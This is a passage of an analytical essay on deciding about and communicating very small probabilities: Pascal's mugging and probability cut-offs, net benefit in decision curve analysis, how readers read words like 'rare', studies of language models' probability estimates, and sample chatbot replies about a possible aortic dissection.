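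That choice depends on the base rate. The figures come from questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%. If they also held for threats with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, catching 99% of threats instead of 84% would add about 2,700 false alarms for each extra threat caught. This is worthwhile only if missing a threat is more than 2,700 times as bad as a false alarm. Tetlock's main point is that someone who accepts the trade without stating a base rate has still assumed one, and that seems right. If nobody judged how probable a threat was, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a new technology.

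Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Under the action threshold, a precaution is worth taking at 1% if its benefit in a pandemic is more than 99 times the harm of taking it needlessly. At 10%, the benefit only has to be more than 9 times the harm. The higher estimate therefore changes the decision for every precaution whose benefit is between 9 and 99 times its harm.

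But they concede that such methods may become almost worthless as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly this happens. Taleb's worry is therefore reasonable for the most extreme risks, where the threshold may be one in a million and no forecaster has shown they can distinguish that from one in ten million. A model can still help there by reporting how probable the catastrophe would have to be for a precaution to be worthwhile.

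### Pascal's mugging

If $B$ is unbounded, the threshold can be arbitrarily small. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and offers Pascal a deal instead. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day of life. He gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having magic powers and using them to keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet. Pascal hands it over because the expected gain is 100 happy days and he gives up only one. Here $B$ is $10^{18}$ times $H$, so the probability of $10^{-16}$ is a hundred times the action threshold.

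Pascal reasons better earlier in the dialogue. He gives perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times as much, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never raises the expected payoff. Pascal loses the wallet when he accepts the same probability for promises of every size. He also has no evidence that could distinguish a probability of $10^{-16}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, or that makes a reward for paying more likely than a reward for refusing.

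This reply works less well against *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a stranger in a pub asks for a pint. Without invoking magic, he relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

Bradley Monton goes further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that we should treat very small probabilities as zero when we make decisions, whatever is at stake. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists some proposed cut-offs. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and reasonable people ignored it. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. Monton's own figure is 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the cut-off can vary between people.

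Monton's cut-off would only just let Pascal keep his wallet. Pascal gave the mugger a 1 in a quadrillion chance of having magic powers at all, which is above the cut-off. Kosonen points out that this problem remains above any cut-off, because a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize would still beat any certain good. Buffon's figure is too high for medicine. The chance of a dissection among all emergency department visitors is 1 in 12,200, so a doctor who followed Buffon would ignore it until the patient mentioned chest pain.

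Cut-offs also discard useful distinctions. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that once risks fall below the cut-off, someone who uses it becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, or between a bad outcome and a far worse one. But doing without a cut-off has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, divide the theories that avoid contradictory preferences into "reckless" ones, which can give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something greater, and "timid" ones, which can refuse a vastly better prize because it is very slightly less likely.

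### Splitting a risk until it disappears

A more practical problem with a cut-off is that the probability of a possibility depends on how finely one describes it. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large $N$. If $N$ is 20,000, the average prize is about \$10,000, and the most a player can lose is a dollar. But each result has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, so anyone who ignored probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would ignore every result and see no reason to play.

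The same thing happens with diagnoses. A cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would remove all 300 of the rare diseases in the earlier example, although their combined probability was 15%. Kosonen discusses fixing this by grouping outcomes of equal value. For a model's reports, it seems better to group hypotheses by the check that would test them. If one blood test would reveal any of 50 diseases, the model should use their total probability to decide whether to recommend the test.

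Risks can also be split between people. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, consider a risk that looks negligible in every town but will almost certainly kill somebody in the country. For example, if a chemical gives each person a 1 in a million chance of dying, a town of 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance of at least one death. Across 5,000 such towns, that chance is 99.3%. They conclude that a cut-off applied locally can permit a risk that is almost certain to kill someone, while one applied to the whole population over all time requires information that no regulator has.

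Splitting by time has the same effect. The chance of dying on any one drive is tiny, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. The post therefore treats wearing a seat belt as a standing commitment, which makes more sense than deciding again before each trip.

### One answer and millions of answers

A chatbot will answer many people with chest pain in much the same way, so its reply is also in effect a policy. Among a million people with the same risk as emergency patients, about 1,020 would have a dissection. At the response rates assumed earlier, a bare mention of dissection would send about 306 of those 1,020 people to hospital, along with about 300,000 people who don't have one. A mention that describes the warning signs would send about 816 people with a dissection and about 50,000 without.

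If a mention is worthwhile for one reader, it is worthwhile on average for a million similar readers, because the benefits and harms grow together. Scale by itself therefore does not change the threshold. But with a million readers, a developer can no longer assume that the bad outcome probably won't happen. Scale can also raise $H$, since 300,000 extra visits would lengthen the wait for people with heart attacks. And a model that puts the probability of dissection ten times too high makes that error everywhere it is used, whereas a doctor's misjudgment affects one practice. A developer should therefore set thresholds by testing a policy on large groups of users, even if each answer looks harmless.

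### Net benefit

Researchers who develop medical prediction models have a measure for such tests, called net benefit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines it as

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients and $p_t$ is the action threshold. The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as correct ones. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The threshold is 10%, with odds of 1:9, so missing a cancer counts as nine times worse than a needless biopsy.

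Net benefit reflects both discrimination and calibration, which helps when one model discriminates better and another is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* describes what may be such a case, in which the prostate cancer model that ranked patients better was also somewhat miscalibrated. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) reports that newer reporting guidelines recommend or at least mention net benefit.

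This table gives the net benefit of the two hypothetical cutoffs described earlier at three action thresholds, for all 9,800 patients with chest pain, 10 of whom have a dissection. Net benefit is measured in dissections found.

| Policy | Dissections flagged | Others flagged | 1 in 51 | 1 in 501 | 1 in 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High cutoff | 5 | 100 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
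| Low cutoff | 9 | 1,000 | −11.0 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Warn everybody | 10 | 9,790 | −185.8 | −9.6 | 9.0 |

At a threshold of 1 in 501, the low cutoff is as good as finding seven dissections with no false alarms. If a needless visit is counted as ten times as bad, the threshold is about 1 in 51 and the high cutoff is best. Warning everybody is best only when a missed dissection is about 10,000 times as bad as a needless visit, and then only barely. A decision curve plots each policy's value over a range of thresholds, so people with different priorities can find the policy that suits them best. Vickers and colleagues, for example, contrast a patient who has young children and wants to find any cancer early with a patient who dislikes invasive procedures.

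Net benefit penalizes a wrong probability only if it leads to a wrong decision. At a threshold of 1 in 501, a model isn't penalized for estimating 1 in a million when the true probability is 1 in 5,000, because both are below the threshold. Net benefit therefore suits a test of reports better than the Brier or log score, as long as the threshold is right. But the table counts flags, and a flag helps only if the reader responds. To evaluate a chatbot's reports, researchers would have to show them to a random half of users and count the dissections found and the needless visits in both halves. With 1 dissection in 980 patients, that would take hundreds of thousands of people.

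### What developers ask of their models

The principles that AI companies publish for their models are relevant to this question but don't settle it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It also says that a model can limit the harm from its mistakes by expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own informed decisions. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, expressing uncertainty was a guideline in an earlier version of the spec. Guidelines are the instructions that context can most easily override.

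In one of OpenAI's examples, as phosseini summarises it on a personal website, a user reports feeling dizzy, and the model should give general causes such as dehydration or low blood pressure and encourage the user to see a health professional. Both causes are common, but a doctor's list of diagnoses not to miss would include a stroke, for which treatment has to start within hours. A user who hears only about dehydration may wait until next week. The model could add in one sentence that sudden dizziness with slurred speech or a drooping face needs an ambulance, and this warning would mostly affect the users who need it.

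Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for a model that is exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. A reply could fit that description whether or not it mentions dissection. Either company could set a more specific rule by stating how many needless hospital visits it is willing to cause for each dissection found. If the company chose 500, the model would mention dissection when the probability of it was at least 1 in 501, and outside researchers could measure whether the model's replies do more good than harm by the company's own standard.

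## How to word a small probability

A model that has good reason to mention an aortic dissection still has to express its probability in a word or a number, and readers can interpret either very differently from what the model meant. Researchers have studied this mostly in leaflets about medicines. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18.0% on average, while those who read the equivalent number put it at 2.1%. For "common", the averages were 34.2% and 8.1%.

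In European drug labelling, a rare side effect is one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. Giving patients a number made their overestimates of this risk much smaller, but they were still too high by a factor of about 20 or more.

The words also affect what people say they would do. The meta-analysis *Words or numbers?* pooled seven comparisons with 532 observations and found that verbal descriptions of side effects influenced hypothetical decisions about taking a drug more than numbers did.

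People who overestimate "rare" don't seem to use the word for fairly frequent events. *Risk communication in clinical trials* reports a test in which participants chose a label for each of five frequencies. Only 24% called 1 in 4,000 "rare", as the European rules do, and 34% called it "uncommon", the label for more frequent side effects. Someone who thinks 1 in 4,000 is uncommon should take "rare" to mean something even less likely, yet the statin patients took it to mean 18%.

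These were different people, but the results suggest that readers don't attach a fixed number to each word. *What do we know about communicating risk?*, a review about serious but rare drug risks, similarly questions the assumption that a word and a number can stay paired. Perhaps people who choose among five labels spread them over the frequencies they are shown, while people who see only the word "rare" have to guess a percentage and seldom think of one below 1%.

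Printing the word and the number together works fairly well. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect* reports a survey of 1,003 people in England who read labels worded this way. Only 5.8% thought they were likely or very likely to get a "rare" side effect, and 4.1% a "very rare" one. The question was too coarse to show whether the others could tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

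### Percentages, "1 in N" and counts

Psychologists have argued for almost three decades about whether people understand frequencies better than percentages, and *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) considers it unclear which format is best, if any. For probabilities near zero, frequencies have a practical advantage. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) points out that percentages below 1% require decimals, which expected frequencies such as "10 in 10,000" avoid. A reader can easily mistake 0.1% for 0.01%, or even for 1%.

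"1 in N" also avoids decimals, but it makes comparisons harder. Some readers judge by the size of the second number and conclude that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. If a chatbot lists a heart attack at 1 in 33 and a dissection at 1 in 980, these readers could think the dissection is more likely. With a common denominator, the figures are about 300 in 10,000 and 10 in 10,000, which makes the order obvious.

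The format can also make a single risk seem larger. In 2011, Stefania Pighin and colleagues found that people judged a chance written as "1 in N", such as 1 in 200, to be greater than the same chance written with a larger numerator, such as 5 in 1,000. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues later confirmed the effect but found it was smaller than the first experiments suggested.

Natural frequencies can also mislead readers who overlook a change of denominator. Of 10,000 emergency patients with symptoms that could fit acute aortic syndrome, about 26 have it. About 4,350 of the 10,000 would have a positive D-dimer, and 25 of those have the syndrome. These counts make the calculation easy to check, but a reader who notices only 26 and then 25 might think that the positive test had slightly lowered the risk. The risk has roughly doubled, because 25 in 4,350 is about 58 in 10,000.

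A common denominator matters even more for a range. In the "1 in N" format, the 0.14% to 0.42% range for acute aortic syndrome becomes "between 1 in 710 and 1 in 240", where the larger number means the smaller risk. "Between 14 and 42 in 10,000" is much easier to read.

### Comparisons with familiar risks

Comparing a small probability with the risk of a lightning strike is useful only if the reader knows how likely lightning is to kill someone. People's ideas about such risks are compressed: they overestimate rare causes of death relative to common ones. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reanalyses eleven sets of estimates of how many people die from various causes. If $p$ is the true frequency and $z$ is the estimate, the answers roughly follow

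$$z = c\,p^{\,b}$$

where $c$ is a constant and the median value of $b$ is 0.48. Accurate estimates would give a $b$ of 1. At 0.48, people judge a cause of death that is 10,000 times rarer than another to be only about 80 times rarer. "About as likely as dying from lightning" will therefore often suggest too high a probability, unless the writer also gives the figure for lightning.

Giving a comparison alongside the figure can help. In the interview with Luisa Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of roughly 1 in 50,000. One good guess is weak evidence, and Karger says researchers don't yet know whether such reference points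 improve estimates on average.

The risks being compared also have to cover the same period. The lightning figure covers a lifetime, while a man with chest pain wants to know about a condition he may have now. A new scale avoids misleading comparisons, but readers would have to learn what its numbers mean. *The Improbability Scale* (Ritchie, 2005) proposed one for scientific predictions so that the public would not have to compare figures like $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$.

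### How the question changes the answer

Formats also affect the people who supply the estimates. Alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the organizers surveyed several hundred members of the public online. The median estimates for 2100 were a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. The organizers then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of unlikely events and their probabilities. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, decreases by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

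The second survey asked for odds instead of percentages and also introduced the very low examples, though people often attribute the drop in estimates to the odds format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, readers disagreed about which change mattered more, and one proposed a test. One group would see percentages that included tiny ones, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and another would see "1 in N" figures no lower than 1 in 100. If the examples caused the drop, the first group should give lower estimates, and if the odds format did, the second group should.

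Karger describes a follow-up that suggests the examples influenced people's answers. When the organizers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only "as unlikely as anything on your list", in which case 1 in 15 million is no better an estimate than 5%. People can use numbers as loosely as words. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, took an optimistic view of the risk of AI extinction in an interview, yet put the chance at perhaps 15%.

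The experts and superforecasters did not take this test. A staff member at the institute thought it would have affected them less, because they knew more about the subject or about probability. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be large compared with the eightfold disagreement between the two groups about extinction from AI by 2100.

Language models also follow numbers in a prompt, as GPT-5 Mini did when it returned the sample value of 0.65. One answer to one prompt is therefore poor evidence of what a model "believes" about a very unlikely event. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a measure that would suit this problem. A researcher asks the same question with a high and a low number in the prompt and calculates

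$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

An index of 0 means that the example numbers in the prompt had no effect on the model's estimates, and 1 means that the estimates moved in full proportion to them. Suppose a model answers 1 in 200 when the example is 1 in 100, and 1 in 20,000 when the example is 1 in a million. The estimates differ by a factor of 100 and the examples by a factor of 10,000, so the index is 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. The experiment presents the same numbers as coming from either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable source. A sensible model should ignore them in the first case and give them some weight in the second.

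A developer who wants small probabilities from a model could try several prompt formats and sets of examples on risks with known frequencies, such as causes of death, and keep the prompt that gives the most accurate answers. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, or lower, and then for a figure. The suggestion is meant for human forecasters but would be easy to test on models. The list of options should extend well below any plausible answer, and the developer should check whether removing the lowest option changes the model's answer.

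### Probability words in language models

A model that words its estimate as "unlikely" introduces a further error if people attach a different number to that word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested whether people and models attach the same numbers to eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each of 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open models, ten times for the whole number from 0 to 100 that each expression stood for, and compared the averages with an older synthesis of 20 studies of people.

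The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the expected values. They gave most of the other words higher numbers than people do. For example, the averages for "unlikely" and "likely" added up to about 96 in models and 85 in people. Weak evidence suggested that the shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely". Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its numbers more consistent but did not bring them closer to people's.

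Models and people differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others take it to mean about 50%. A chatbot that tells two men with chest pain that an aortic dissection is "possible" could leave one unconcerned and the other convinced that he has a 50% chance of having one.

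When a model calls a 1 in 1,000 risk of a side effect "unlikely", readers will probably overestimate the risk. The word suggests a probability far above 0.1%, so this can happen even if readers and the model understand it in the same way. Petridis and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that readers will infer a lower probability than the model assigned. That seems right for moderate probabilities, but overestimation is the larger problem for a risk this small.

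The experiment can't show how models word such risks, because its scale has no value between 0 and 1%. A model would have to round 1 in 980 to 0, the number for "impossible", or to 1, which is ten times too high. A second test had the same limit. In it, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word, and later asked for the number the word represented. GPT-5.5 did best, but its second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points. Four smaller models did worse than they would have by answering 50 every time. A version of the test with probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million would be more informative about rare events.

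A model should state a small probability as a number and use a word like "unlikely" only alongside it. This matters particularly when one model passes an estimate to another, because each translation into words and back can add an error much larger than the original probability.

### The lowest category on official scales

Several organizations have tried to solve the problem by defining their words. Their scales differ most in how finely they divide the range near zero. The table applies these scales to the two American figures for aortic dissection, 1 in 980 emergency patients with chest pain and 1 in 12,200 emergency patients overall.

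| Scale | Lowest category | Range | Label for 1 in 980 | Label for 1 in 12,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council, seven equal steps | Remote | 0–14% | Remote | Remote |
| US Director of National Intelligence, 2015 | Remote | 1–5% | None | None |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
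| European drug labels | Very rare | Below 1 in 10,000 | Uncommon | Very rare |

Only the drug labels separate the two figures, because their categories get narrower by a factor of ten at each step. The other scales suit questions about wars or the climate, where analysts can seldom justify finer distinctions. But even the drug labels put everything below 1 in 10,000 into one category, so they would not help anyone compare the risks of two physics experiments.

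The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high", describes how much good evidence supports a finding and how well that evidence agrees. For example, we can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Without this separation, "low confidence in a dissection" is as ambiguous as "I'm not sure". Friedman, Baker and colleagues write in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that American intelligence analysts recognise the distinction in principle but often blur it. Their example is a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. It included a scale of fourteen probability terms, but its key judgements gave only levels of confidence.

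### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. Many analysts still prefer words because they think numeric probabilities can convey what one intelligence textbook calls "a degree of precision that does not exist".

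Friedman and colleagues tested whether numerical forecasts contain information that would be lost by putting them into words. They replaced each of 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, with the midpoint of the range that a word would cover, and measured how much the Brier score got worse. If the extra digits were only noise, this rounding would not worsen the score.

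Rounding the superforecasters' forecasts to seven equal ranges raised their average error by 40%, although the median rise was only 10%. With the 2015 scale, whose lowest category is much narrower, the average rise was 6%. The loss was concentrated in forecasts near 0 and 100%. For forecasts between 0 and 14%, rounding made the superforecasters' scores worse by 86% on average and by 32% at the median.

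A short calculation shows why the loss is so large there. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event with a true probability of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and rounding the forecast to 7% raises that score by 36%. At a true probability of 0.1%, the same rounding makes the expected score nearly six times as bad. The absolute increase is tiny in both cases, but it can matter a lot to someone whose threshold for acting is 1 in 501.

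The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* quotes Friedman as saying that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities. The published results support this for superforecasters but not for forecasters in general. Across all forecasters, rounding the lowest forecasts improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%. Ordinary forecasters had probably given too many probabilities close to zero, so rounding those to 7% corrected some of their overconfidence.

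Friedman and colleagues' results show that skilled people can distinguish 2% from 7%, but they also provide little evidence about risks below 1%. The researchers changed forecasts of zero to 1% when calculating the log score, and the Brier score is too insensitive in this range to help.

The same method could also test whether the exact digits in a model's near-zero probabilities contain information. The results from the simulated city are not encouraging, since every model would have scored better by forecasting 5% for every rare event. A model with that record should give a broad range until its scores improve.

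A stated probability is sometimes falsely precise, but replacing it with a vague word discards the order of magnitude along with the doubtful digits. Rounding to one significant figure keeps the order of magnitude and changes the probability by at most about a third. Stating the figure's range and source shows the reader how far to trust it.

### One diagnosis, reported three ways

Suppose that the man with chest pain has gone to an emergency department, where his D-dimer was positive, and he asks a chatbot whether something could be wrong with his aorta. A vague answer might be:

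> It's possible that you have a serious problem with your aorta, but this is rare. You may want to discuss it with your doctor.

Nothing in this answer is false, but "possible" could suggest a chance near zero or near 50%, and patients in the statin study took "rare" to mean an 18% chance. The answer also doesn't account for the test result, and "may want to" gives him no reason to speak to the doctor today rather than next week.

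A falsely precise answer might be:

> Your probability of acute aortic syndrome is 0.5757%.

This is the exact result of applying Bayes' rule to a base rate of 0.26% and the test's published accuracy. It is more useful than the vague answer because he learns that the probability is below 1%. But the base rate comes from only 14 cases, so the last three digits are meaningless. He also can't tell from "your probability" which group the figure is based on, and he still doesn't know what to do.

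A complete answer might be:

> You probably don't have acute aortic syndrome, which includes tears in the aorta, but it can be fatal, so it's important to ask the doctor now whether you need a CT scan of your aorta. About 26 in 10,000 emergency patients with possible symptoms have the condition. A positive D-dimer test raises that to about 60 in 10,000, though it could be anywhere from 30 to 90. About 4 in 10 people without the condition also test positive. A scan can usually show whether you have it. The staff need to know immediately if the pain suddenly gets worse, feels tearing or spreads to your back, or if you feel faint.

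The recommended check comes first because a frightened reader may not finish the paragraph. The base rate and the estimate have the same denominator, so he can see that the test result roughly doubled a small probability. He can also see where the answer might be wrong. For example, a doctor who has already noticed that his blood pressure differs between his arms would know that 26 in 10,000 is too low a starting point for him.

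The range of 30 to 90 covers only the uncertainty in the base rate. The test's accuracy could also differ for patients like him, so a model writing for a doctor should add that. The extra sentence probably wouldn't change the patient's next step, which is to ask about the scan.
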